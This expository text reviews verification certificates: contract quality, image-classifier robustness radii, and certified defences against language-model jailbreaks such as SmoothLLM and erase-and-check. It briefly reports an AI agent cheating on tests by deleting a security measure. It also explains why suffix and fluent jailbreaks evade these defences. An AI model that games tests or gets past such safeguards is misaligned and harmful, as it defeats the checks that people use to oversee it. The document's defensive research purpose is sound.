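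Huang and colleagues also give an example where comparison with a reference stops being useful. A program searches a list for a name and reports whether it found it. The reference contract requires only that if the program reports success, the name is in the list, so a program that always reports failure would satisfy it. This contract rejected two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained with a Re:Form-style reward added a clause requiring success if the name came first in the list. That made the contract stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, but the contract still rejected only five of the eight. The model trained on wrong outputs wrote a contract covering every position, which rejected all eight.

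### Removing defective tasks

Trivial contracts can also distort the benchmarks that researchers use to compare tools. While preparing tasks to test a proof-repair tool, Yang, Sun and colleagues (*EXVERUS*, 2026) found that many were trivial to verify because their preconditions and postconditions were always true. They asked a language model five times, with slightly different prompts, whether each task was trivial, and removed the tasks for which most answers were yes. This left 67 tasks.

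A model can judge a contract whose defect no simple rule would catch, but it does not prove its verdict. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) measured how unreliable such verdicts can be for a different defect, a contradiction between a programming task's tests and its description. An AI agent given such a task may cheat to pass the tests. In one case, a corrupted test led an agent to delete a security measure that the description said to keep.

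Before any agent starts work, one system tries to prove that a task's description and tests contradict each other. Without seeing the tests, a model turns the description into a specification in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The model then translates the tests separately and connects them to the specification, and Lean checks whether the two conflict.

On deliberately corrupted tasks, the system detected up to 72.8 per cent of the conflicts and proved up to 51.1 per cent, depending on the language model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrongly reported "no conflict" for 8.1 per cent of the corrupted tasks, compared with 39.8 per cent for a majority vote of five judgements by the same model. This rate was lower partly because the system answered "inconclusive" in 34.9 per cent of cases, which the vote never did. The system also raised false alarms on 6.0 per cent of sound tasks, compared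 with 2.3 per cent for the vote.

The Lean proof covers only the translations of the description and tests. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 60 of the translations used in successful proofs and judged 52 faithful, two too weak and six spurious.

This method detects impossible tasks but misses those that are too easy. If the description asks for a sorted copy of a list but the tests check only that the output is sorted, a correct program still passes, so there is no conflict to prove.

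### What each check would catch

The sorting example shows how the automatic checks differ. Suppose the user wants ascending order and a model might write any of four postconditions. For the last one, the program sorts in descending order.

| Postcondition | Ban on writing "ensures true" | Proof that it is always true | Tests with wrong outputs | Search for a second allowed output | Comparison with a correct reference |
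|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| *b* has at least 0 items | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| *b* is sorted | Missed | Missed | Caught if a wrong output is sorted | Caught | Caught |
| *b* is in descending order, with the same items | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

A ban takes little effort to apply but is easy to evade, even by accident. Vempaty and colleagues require a postcondition to refer to a separate specification, but this rule has the same weakness because that specification may itself always be true. They acknowledge that the rule also rejects meaningful postconditions written directly into the contract.

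The tests miss the descending order because the program determines which outputs count as wrong. If the program has a bug, a contract that describes the bug exactly gets a perfect score. The tests are also finite and work only for contracts that a computer can evaluate on a given input and output.

The search for a second allowed output can raise a false alarm, as when two people have the same age. It can also be inconclusive. Silva and colleagues' tool could not automatically classify 340 of the 3,910 specifications.

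Comparison with a correct reference catches all four, but someone must already have written the right specification. References contain mistakes too. *VerusEval* selected 61 of its 762 reference contracts for closer review and found likely defects in 36. Of the 11 generated contracts that had failed comparison with one defective reference, 10 were equivalent to the repaired version.

### Why intentions escape automatic checks

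All these methods compare a specification with something already written down, such as a program, a set of tests or a description. Suppose two car makers ask for a car that brakes for pedestrians and supply the same description and tests. One wants the car to brake only for people in the road. The other also wants it to brake for someone about to step off the kerb, but has not written this down. An automatic check receives the same information from both, so it has no basis for treating them differently. It will be wrong for one maker whether it approves or rejects a specification that covers only people in the road.

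More computing power or a better language model would not remove this problem, though a better model might guess the likely intention more often. Biyani and Dvijotham found that 51 of their 349 corrupted tests concerned behaviour that the description never specified. They regard "inconclusive" as the right answer for those tasks.

An automatic check can still help by showing a person what a specification allows. Someone who sees that the ladder contract accepts zero extra rungs when the only rung is at height 463 can recognise the mistake without first working out which clause is missing. The developer could show each car maker a simulation of the car passing a pedestrian at the kerb without slowing down, and ask whether that is acceptable.

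## What region a robustness certificate covers

A robustness certificate proves that slight changes to a particular image do not change the label a classifier gives it. Its value depends on which changes count as slight, whether a camera would ever record the changed images, and whether those images should have the same label as the original.

### The ball around an image

A computer stores an image as a list of brightness values, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The ε-ball around an image x contains every image within distance ε of x. Researchers mostly measure distance in one of two ways:

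- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value.
- The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

If four values change by 0.1 each, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1 and the ℓ2 distance is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. A certificate with radius ε for a network N establishes that:

*for every image x′, if the distance from x to x′ is at most ε, then N(x′) = N(x)*

Some input always satisfies this precondition, because the ball of radius ε around x contains x itself. When ε is 0, the ball contains only x, so every classifier satisfies the guarantee. A certificate therefore means little without its radius and distance metric.

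### How a Lipschitz certificate works

A general-purpose verifier can check a chosen radius for an ordinary network, but this needs a lot of computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less, in which the network's design limits how sensitive it can be to changes in its input. Running the network once on an image then gives both a label and a certified radius.

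A classifier gives each possible label a score and chooses the label with the highest. Its scores F have Lipschitz constant L if they never move more than L times as far as the input does:

*‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖*

Suppose a pedestrian detector has L = 1 and gives a photograph scores of 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "no pedestrian". The answer can change only if the gap of 0.5 closes. The shortest way to close it is for the first score to fall by 0.25 and the second to rise by 0.25, which moves the pair of scores by √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.354. Since the scores move no further than the image, the image must also move by at least 0.354. Any photograph closer than that gets the same answer. In general:

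*certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2)*

The √2 applies when distances are ℓ2. With ℓ∞ distances, each score can move by up to L × ε, so the gap between two scores can shrink by up to 2L × ε and the divisor is 2L.

A large gap between scores can't be interpreted unless L is known. Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the gap to 5, but it would also raise L to 10 and leave the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues give an example of an image for which an ordinary network's gap falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a network with L = 1, the certified radius is about 0.24.

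Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. For 20 layers with a constant of 1.5 each, the bound is about 3,325, and the radius in the example would shrink to roughly 0.0001. Designers avoid this by building layers whose constants are at most 1, often from matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They must also train the network to keep its scores well apart. Otherwise, as Brau and colleagues note, its certified radii are correct but close to zero.

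### A classifier that ignores its input

A certificate establishes that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns every input the same label. No change to an image can alter the classifier's output, so it has a certificate for every image at every radius. A pedestrian detector that always outputs "no pedestrian" would be perfectly robust in this sense.

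Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and with a certificate at a stated radius. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images, of which 1,135 show a 1. A classifier that always outputs "1" has a certified accuracy of 11.35 per cent on these images at any radius.

A classifier that always gives the same answer can have high certified accuracy if one label dominates the test set. If 99 of every 100 test photographs contain no pedestrian, a detector that never reports one has a certified accuracy of 99 per cent. Its certified accuracy on the photographs with pedestrians is zero, so a car maker should report that figure separately.

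Certified accuracy can also understate how robust a network is, because a calculated radius may be smaller than the true one. Researchers can find an upper limit on robust accuracy by attacking the network, since every successful attack reveals a real weakness. *LiST* (2026) notes that the true figure lies between the certified accuracy and this limit.

### Current certified accuracies

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the best results for ℓ2 distance now come from Lipschitz networks and from randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over a classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an image. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled Lipschitz networks up to two billion parameters. The table gives LipNeXt's best certified accuracies at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, along with the accuracy a constant classifier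 would get.

| Test images | Number of labels | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.1% |

The researchers added computer-generated images to the training data for the two CIFAR rows. Without these images, the best result on CIFAR-10 was 73.2 per cent.

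These networks clearly depend on their inputs, but the radius is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, each stored as one of 256 levels. A radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 levels, or each of them to change by about two-thirds of a level. When the radius tripled to 108/255, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7 to 55.8 per cent.

Training a network to certify larger radii also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network to certify ImageNet pictures at a radius of 1. Its certified accuracy was 22.4 per cent, and it labelled 41.0 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 57.0 per cent for the network in the table.

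All these results are for image classifiers that don't use attention, the central mechanism in language models. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built around attention) with certificates at comparable radii.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a network, such as its initial weights. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, stopping each when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy. They then ran a leading verifier on every network, using the same 100 test images.

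At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3 per cent of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.057 points. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ widely in how many images the verifier certifies.

The choice of radius partly explains the effect. The average fell from 81.6 per cent at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3 per cent at 0.008, which means many images must have been close to the limit of what the verifier could prove. A slight difference in sensitivity between two networks would then move many images across that limit. On photographs of Mars, which the networks had to classify as showing frost or not, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

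Le and Cao also looked at eleven papers that reported improvements in certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. One of them, LipNeXt, reported a gain of 8 points on ImageNet. But the ten MNIST networks in the experiment had ordinary training, which doesn't aim for large certified radii. Networks designed for certification may vary less, and the experiment did not test any.

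A certificate for one network remains valid even if other seeds would have produced different results. Variation between seeds matters when someone generalises from the certificate, for example by concluding that a training method is better or that retraining will preserve the result. Choosing the best of ten networks may not help much either. Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and checked whether the networks with the most certificates on one half also had the most on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 on MNIST but as low as 0.311 on the Mars photographs. Chance may explain much of the low correlation, since the networks for the Mars photographs differed by only a few certified images.

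### Real images lie outside the balls

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that the certified balls around MNIST training images contained 0 per cent of the test images.

Two people's handwriting can look similar but differ sharply at particular pixels. If one person's stroke is slightly further to the left, some pixels are white in one image and black in the other, so the ℓ∞ distance is close to 1. For every digit, even the two closest images were more than 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition.

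A classifier that distinguishes a 3 from a 5 cannot have ℓ∞ robustness certificates of radius 0.5 or more for both images. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a uniformly grey image with every value at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image, so the balls around the 3 and the 5 both contain it. The classifier would have to label the grey image "3" and "5" at once.

The car has the same problem. Even if the detector had certificates for a million stored photographs, an image of a new pedestrian, or of the same one a step further on, would almost certainly be outside every certified ball.

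### Regions defined by the network's own neurons

Geng and colleagues proposed defining the region by how the network responds to an image instead of by the image's pixels. A hidden neuron in their networks is active if its output is positive and inactive otherwise. Images of the same digit tend to activate many of the same neurons even if their pixels differ. An activation pattern specifies which neurons must be active and which must be inactive, and leaves the rest free.

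To find a pattern for the digit 1, they ran the network on the training images of 1s and listed the neurons that were in the same state for at least 99 per cent of those images. They then used a verifier to prove that the network labels every possible image matching the pattern as "1". The pattern matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of 1s, or 84 per cent. This was the highest share for any digit, compared with 71 per cent for 8.

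The 99 per cent setting is a compromise. A pattern that listed only neurons in the same state for every training image of a 1 had fewer conditions and matched 99 per cent of the test images, but its region was too large. Even within a radius of 0.2 around one image, the verifier could rule out only two of the nine wrong labels.

The network being verified now helps define its own specification, which can make a proof trivial. If the region were defined as "all images that this network labels 1", a proof that the network labels all of them "1" would hold for any network. A region defined by a pattern of hidden neurons is less trivial, since the looser pattern failed verification. But it has a similar weakness, because it excludes any image the network responds to in an unusual way, even if the network mislabels that image.

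For example, a detector might respond strongly to most pedestrians but not to those in dark clothing. A pattern based on its usual response would exclude them, so the proof would not cover the cases that the detector handles worst. The braking rule that applied only when the detector reported a pedestrian had the same fault.

A ball is at least centred on an image that a person has labelled, and it extends that label to nearby images. Only people can check whether an image that matches a pattern shows a 1, by looking at examples. Geng and colleagues show a test image that matches the verified pattern for 1 but has the label 7. They may be right to attribute such cases to ambiguous handwriting, but the proof provides no evidence either way.

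The 84 per cent was therefore measured on test images. The proof concerns how the network's neurons determine its label, and doesn't guarantee that the pattern will match 84 per cent of the 1s the network receives in use. If the handwriting changes, the pattern may match fewer.

In a follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns with as few conditions as possible. Their most thorough method tries removing neurons from a pattern one at a time, and keeps a neuron if verification fails or runs out of time without it. For the digits 0, 1 and 4, it removed about a third of the neurons, and the resulting patterns matched between 97 and 99 per cent of the test images, while balls with a radius of 0.2 still covered none.

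They also drew the regions for one ACAS Xu network in a head-on encounter, within the area where the correct advice is a weak left turn. Balls around three reference points covered 4.23 per cent of that area. A pattern learned from the whole area covered 26.36 per cent, and removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.43 per cent, which left about two-thirds of the area outside the proof.

Patterns may be useful as a warning system while a network runs. For a large image classifier that no verifier could handle, Geng and colleagues estimated patterns without proving anything about them. They then altered images that matched a pattern until the classifier mislabelled them, and the patterns rejected every altered image. But each pattern matched only about 40 per cent of the training images of its class, so a system that accepted only matching images would reject most ordinary images too.

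Specifications can also come from outside the network. For networks that control parts of computer systems, *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives them from existing algorithms that do the same job. These specifications can apply to more than one network, and an expert can judge whether they make sense. This approach is harder to use for pedestrian detection, which has no trusted algorithm to derive them from.

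### Regions defined by generative models

A second neural network can also define the region by generating the images that a certificate should cover. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) trained generative models to produce versions of an image with different brightness, contrast, blur or fog, each controlled by a few internal settings. They connected the generator to the classifier and verified the two as a single network for every combination of settings within a limit.

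Such a region can include changes that are far too large for a ball. Fog, for example, alters nearly every pixel of a photograph but leaves the pedestrian recognisable. The region also doesn't depend on the classifier, so it can't shrink to exclude images that the classifier gets wrong.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator in the specification. They point out that when verification fails, a person can look at the counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A successful proof produces no counterexample to inspect. If the generator always returned the original photograph, whatever its settings, the classifier would pass by labelling that one photograph correctly. An engineer can detect this by generating some images before the proof and checking that they contain fog.

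Wu and colleagues still start from a particular image. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, instead defined a region of typical digits, using a generative model that assigns a probability density to every image. They tested the property that a classifier is always confident when it labels an image as a 7 or an 8. The verifier's counterexamples looked like random noise without the generative model and like handwritten digits with it, so an engineer could learn more from the latter about errors the classifier might make in use.

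Abu Zaid and colleagues ran their experiments on images of only 10 by 10 pixels, using small classifiers with about 90 per cent accuracy. The region they used contained only the most typical 1 per cent of what the generative model would produce. Their proofs that classifiers label every image in a region as 0 covered only part of that 1 per cent. Errors are more likely among unusual images, which this region excludes by design.

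A generator learns from examples, so it can miss the same cases as the classifier. If a car maker trains both on daylight photographs, the generator may never produce a pedestrian at dusk, and then the proof will not cover one.

### When the right label changes inside the ball

Besides missing real images, a ball may include images that should have a different label from the one at its center. Jacobsen and colleagues use the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for a deliberate change that would lead a person to label the image differently but leaves the classifier's answer the same. In the more familiar kind of adversarial example, a harmless change alters the classifier's answer.

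Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 test digits by hand in an image editor to look like other digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.4. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. On the altered digits, the network's labels differed from the human labels 88 per cent of the time.

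Such large changes are possible because a radius of 0.4 can remove most of the contrast between a digit and its background. An editor can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, which leaves the original digit only 0.2 brighter than its surroundings. The editor can also choose which parts of the digit to fade and where to add new strokes.

The certificates were correct. Suppose a network has a certificate for an image of a 3, and someone alters the image, staying within the certified radius, until people read it as a 5. The certificate guarantees that the network still classifies the image as a 3, which is now wrong. Certified accuracy mistakenly counts this as a success because it assumes that the original label is right for every image within the radius.

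Tramèr and colleagues state this as a general limit. Every image has a smallest change that turns it into an example of another class. If the certified radius is larger than that change, the network must mislabel the changed image. If the radius is smaller, the network's label may still change under harmless changes outside the ball. A better measure of distance would avoid this choice, but they prove that finding one that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as the classification task itself.

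Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture moved the picture an ℓ2 distance of 19, far beyond the radius of 1 for which Hu and colleagues have certificates. Small objects are a bigger problem because they occupy few pixels. A distant pedestrian at dusk might be 4 pixels wide and 10 high, which makes 120 values at three colour values per pixel. If each value differs from the dark background by 0.05, erasing the pedestrian moves the photograph by only 0.05 × √120 ≈ 0.55. A certificate with a radius of 1 would then require the detector to give the same answer with or without the pedestrian.

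### Why a small ball is still a useful test

If people would give every image in a ball the same label, a good classifier should too. A classifier that changes its answer within the ball has therefore made a real error, though keeping the same answer throughout does not show that it is good. Geng and colleagues criticise balls for missing unseen images but still describe them as a "fair" way to test robustness.

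This defence works only if the radius is small. When Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand, people gave a new label to 88 per cent of them at a limit of 0.4 and 26 per cent at a limit of 0.3. They did not test much smaller limits, but at 0.05 a white stroke on a black background keeps 90 per cent of its contrast, which leaves little room to turn one digit into another. The erased pedestrian in the example is also well outside a ball of radius 36/255, or about 0.14.

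A ball small enough to preserve labels contains few other real images. On MNIST, balls with a radius of 0.2 covered no test images, while at 0.3 a person could change the correct label of about one digit in four. There is no sign that any radius between them would cover a useful share of new handwritten digits without including some that deserve a different label.

Training for robustness may also make a network less accurate outside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks to resist changes of various sizes, then tested them on altered digits that people had relabelled. Even networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. The altered digits were well outside the range these networks had trained on, so a certificate at that radius would not have required the mistakes. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training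 data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Despite both criticisms, a certified accuracy of 81.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 means that, for 81.7 per cent of the test images, no change within a radius of 36/255 that preserves the correct label can make the network give a wrong answer. Changes this small nearly always preserve the label. The certified accuracy of 87 per cent on MNIST does not support the corresponding claim at a radius of 0.4, because too many changes of that size alter the digit.

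A car maker can use certificates with a small radius to rule out that faint interference with a stored photograph, even if malicious, would make the detector miss the pedestrian in it. To estimate how often the detector will miss new pedestrians, the car maker still has to test it on new photographs, including ones taken at dusk.

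## Certificates that assume how an attack behaves

A robustness certificate for an image covers any change an attacker makes to the image within a set size limit. Some certificates for language models also assume something about how the attack behaves, such as that it stops working once a few characters change. If that assumption is false, the mathematics is still correct but the guarantee does not apply.

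### Voting over noisy images

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a program makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each brightness value, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Suppose there are two labels, and the classifier gives the winning one to a noisy copy with probability p. The result of the vote then stays the same for every image within an ℓ2 distance of:

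*R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)*

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.29 for 0.989.

If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the distribution of noisy copies moves by d too. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier, among all those that give the winning label with probability p, would lose the most votes from this shift. Its probability of giving that label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹, and stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the theorem needs no assumption about the network or how the attacker chooses the change.

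Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.25 and a pedestrian detector reports a pedestrian in 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. The Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard lower limit on a probability estimated from a count, gives p ≥ 0.989 with 99.9 per cent confidence. The certified radius is then 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. The procedure has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of returning a radius that is too large, and it gives no certificate unless the lower limit is above one half.

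This condition makes small samples nearly useless. If all n copies agree, the lower limit at the same confidence is 0.001^(1/n), which gives a radius of 0.95 for 100,000 copies and 0.38 for 100. For ten copies, the lower limit is 0.501 and the radius is less than 0.001.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies randomized smoothing to models that answer questions about an image. A second model judges whether each answer is harmful, and the vote is taken over these judgements. The proof still limits the attacker only by distance from the original input, but it now also needs an assumption about the judge. If the judge errs at a rate e below one half and labels a share q of the answers harmless, the share that is actually harmless is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). This is more than half whenever q is, so if the judge labels most answers harmless, most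 of them are.

That argument uses the same error rate for harmful and harmless answers. Suppose instead that the judge passes 40 per cent of harmful answers and makes no other mistakes. If only a third of the answers are harmless, it will label 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 60 per cent of them harmless, and the vote will be wrong.

### The k-unstable assumption

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a language model's training to refuse harmful requests. Some jailbreaks add a string of characters, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts smoothing to defend against these jailbreaks. It makes several copies of each prompt, replaces randomly chosen characters in each copy, and collects the model's answers. It returns a harmful answer only if more than half of the answers are harmful.

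To calculate how often this works, Robey and colleagues assumed that the suffix is "k-unstable":

*the attack fails if k or more characters of the suffix have changed, and works otherwise*

They called this a "simplifying" assumption and supported it with measurements. For some kinds of change, altering 10 per cent of a suffix's characters reduced the attack's success rate to below 1 per cent.

The rest of the proof calculates how likely a random replacement is to hit at least k characters of the suffix, and how likely that is to happen in at least half of the copies. The resulting formula depends only on the lengths of the prompt and suffix, the size of the alphabet, the number of replaced characters, the number of copies, and k. A carefully trained model and a carelessly trained one therefore get the same guarantee if k is the same. The proof does not use the network itself, because the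 assumption already states how the model responds to altered prompts. This is why ten copies can produce a strong guarantee here, while ten noisy photographs prove almost nothing.

The argument for the guarantee depends on the first half of the assumption, that enough changes always stop the attack. The second half, that the attack still works after fewer changes, only makes the estimate more cautious.

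### What happened when researchers measured it

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama2 and Vicuna, two language models with 7 billion parameters each. Starting from 500 harmful requests, they used two known types of attack, one that produces nearly meaningless suffixes and one that produces fluent text. They then measured how often the attacks still worked after i characters had changed. In every combination of model, attack and type of change, the results fitted a curve of this form:

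*success rate after i changes ≈ a × e^(−bi) + c*

Under the strict assumption, the success rate would be zero after k or more changes. Instead, it fell quickly and levelled off at a value c above zero. For meaningless suffixes on Llama2 with scattered replacements, the fitted curve starts at 31 per cent, falls to 4.4 per cent after six changes and levels off at 1.3 per cent. The success rates of fluent attacks generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher.

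The strict assumption was too optimistic, although Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe it as "overly conservative". The success rate never reaches zero, so some attacks survive changes that should have stopped them.

Their replacement assumption allows for attacks that survive these changes. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack still works with probability at most ε after at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Setting ε to 0 restores the first half of the old assumption.

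### From one altered copy to a majority

Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, of which the last 100 are the suffix. SmoothLLM replaces 24 characters in each copy, and k is 8.

The first stage is to find the chance that at least 8 of the 24 replacements land in the suffix. This is like drawing 24 balls from an urn with 100 red balls and 140 white ones. The number of red balls, X, has a hypergeometric distribution:

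*Pr(X = i) = C(100, i) × C(140, 24 − i) / C(240, 24)*

C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. On average 10 replacements land in the suffix, and the chance of 8 or more is 0.863. (The original SmoothLLM formula also allows for a new character that happens to match the old one. With an alphabet of 100 characters, this lowers the figure to 0.853.)

When at least 8 characters change, the model gives a harmless answer with probability at least 1 − ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra make the pessimistic assumption that the attack always works on the other copies. The probability that a single copy produces a harmless answer is therefore at least:

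*α = (1 − ε) × 0.863*

With ε = 0.05, α is 0.820.

The second stage is the vote. With ten copies, SmoothLLM succeeds if at least five answers are harmless, because it counts a tie as a success. If the copies are independent, the probability of this is at least:

*C(10, 5) α⁵(1 − α)⁵ + C(10, 6) α⁶(1 − α)⁴ + ... + C(10, 10) α¹⁰*

For α = 0.820 the total is 0.996. If ε is 0.5 instead, α falls to 0.431 and the total to 0.447.

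| ε | Minimum chance that one copy gives a harmless answer | Minimum chance that the ten-copy vote does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 82.0% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 77.7% | 98.9% |
| 0.2 | 69.0% | 94.5% |
| 0.3 | 60.4% | 84.0% |
| 0.5 | 43.1% | 44.7% |

The prompt, model and defence are the same in every row, and only ε changes. The low figures are only lower bounds, so 44.7 per cent doesn't mean that the defence fails more often than it works. If a 5–5 tie counted as a failure, the figures would be 97.9 per cent for ε = 0.05 and 22.4 per cent for ε = 0.5.

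Adding copies to the majority vote moves the certified figure further from one half but provides no more information about the attack. When ε is below about 0.42, α is above one half, and enough copies bring the figure arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. When ε is higher, adding copies drives the figure towards zero.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra also offer a tighter bound, which uses the fitted curve to estimate how often fewer than k changes are enough to stop the attack. With the Llama2 curve and ε = 0.05, this reduces the maximum chance of failure in the example from about 1 in 270 to about 1 in 400,000. The improvement comes entirely from the curve and from treating the copies as independent. An experiment with 500 requests is too small to test a failure rate that low.

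### What the number ε leaves out

The definition gives each suffix its own ε, but the measured success rates are averages over many prompts. An average of 5 per cent could mean that every suffix survives 5 per cent of the time, or that one suffix in twenty always survives and the others never do. In the second case, voting can't help against the resistant suffix, because all ten copies fail together. The guarantee averaged over all the suffixes would then be 94.9 per cent instead of 99.6, and an attacker who knew which suffix was resistant would use only that one.

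The average may also include attacks that never worked. If the fitted curve for Llama2 is accurate at zero changes, only 31 per cent of the unaltered prompts succeeded. The 4.4 per cent that succeeded after six changes would then be about 14 per cent of those that worked unaltered, assuming the changes did not make any failed attack succeed. Since a defence matters only against attacks that work, 14 per cent would be the more relevant estimate.

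In one worked example, a company chooses ε = 0.05 as its "risk tolerance" and finds that k = 6 is the smallest value at which the fitted curve is below that level. Although the company can choose how much risk to accept, it has no control over how often an attack survives. The example also takes k from the fitted curve with no margin for error.

A larger experiment would reduce the error in estimating ε for the attacks it includes, but not for others. In Gaussian smoothing, the defender draws the noise, so a larger sample brings the estimate of p closer to the true value. To estimate ε, the defender has to use existing attacks, and the next attacker can invent a different one. The original certificate claimed to cover every suffix that met its condition, but a certificate with a measured ε supports a claim only about attacks like those measured, on the same model.

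In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested SmoothLLM against a different kind of attack. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts written as fluent text, in which the harmful intent lies in the meaning of the whole prompt, and ran them on six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they predicted that changing a few characters would make little difference. The attacks succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time on average without a defence and 15.2 per cent with SmoothLLM. On one model, Phi-4, the success rate rose from 24 to 38 per cent, but this could be due to chance because they compared many combinations of model and defence without correcting for the number of comparisons.

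The formula gives no guarantee for such prompts. If the whole prompt carries the attack and changing 24 characters can never stop it, the first-stage probability is zero, and so is the certified figure, whatever ε is. A defence can still work where its certificate doesn't apply. In the original experiments, SmoothLLM halved the success rate of one fluent attack on Vicuna and GPT-4.

### Limiting the added text instead

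*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a certificate for text that limits only how much text the attacker adds, without assuming how the attack responds to changes. Its method, erase-and-check, deletes the last token (a word or piece of a word) of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

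If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The method therefore detects attacked requests at least as often as the filter detects the originals. Kumar and colleagues measured the filter's detection rate on the original requests, without running any attacks, and found it was 92 per cent with Llama 2 as the filter. A filter that flagged everything would score 100 per cent, so they also tested the method on safe prompts. It accepted 97 per cent of them with d set to 20.

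This condition limits what the attacker may change, as a distance limit on an image does, and the proof covers every addition the condition allows, including ones nobody has invented. Checking takes more computation when the attacker can insert text elsewhere. If the added tokens can be scattered anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, the number of versions to check grows as n^d.

The condition can still fail to match real attacks. If the attacker rewords the request instead of adding to it, deleting parts of the prompt will not recover a version that the filter would recognise. Attacks using the fluent prompts that Pratap and colleagues collected had an average success rate of 13.2 per cent whether the defence erased up to 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the prompt, almost the same as with no defence.

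*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) also specifies the allowed changes, by counting the changed tokens and measuring how far each one moves in the model's embedding space, which represents each token as a list of numbers. Its certificate covers any suffix of a fixed length.

### The case for a certificate that may be wrong

An engineer with enough attacks to estimate ε could instead run the complete defence on them and count the failures. That would be simpler than using the formula, and it would reveal any suffix that defeats all ten copies at once. The formula is more useful for planning, because it predicts how the result will change with more copies or more replaced characters.

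Its other advantage is that its condition is explicit. Kumarappan and Mehrotra could show that the k-unstable assumption was false only because Robey and colleagues had stated it precisely. When a defence came without a theorem, Pratap and colleagues had to reconstruct its assumption from a description of the design. They argue that developers should publish the assumption each defence depends on, in a form that others can test before an attacker does.

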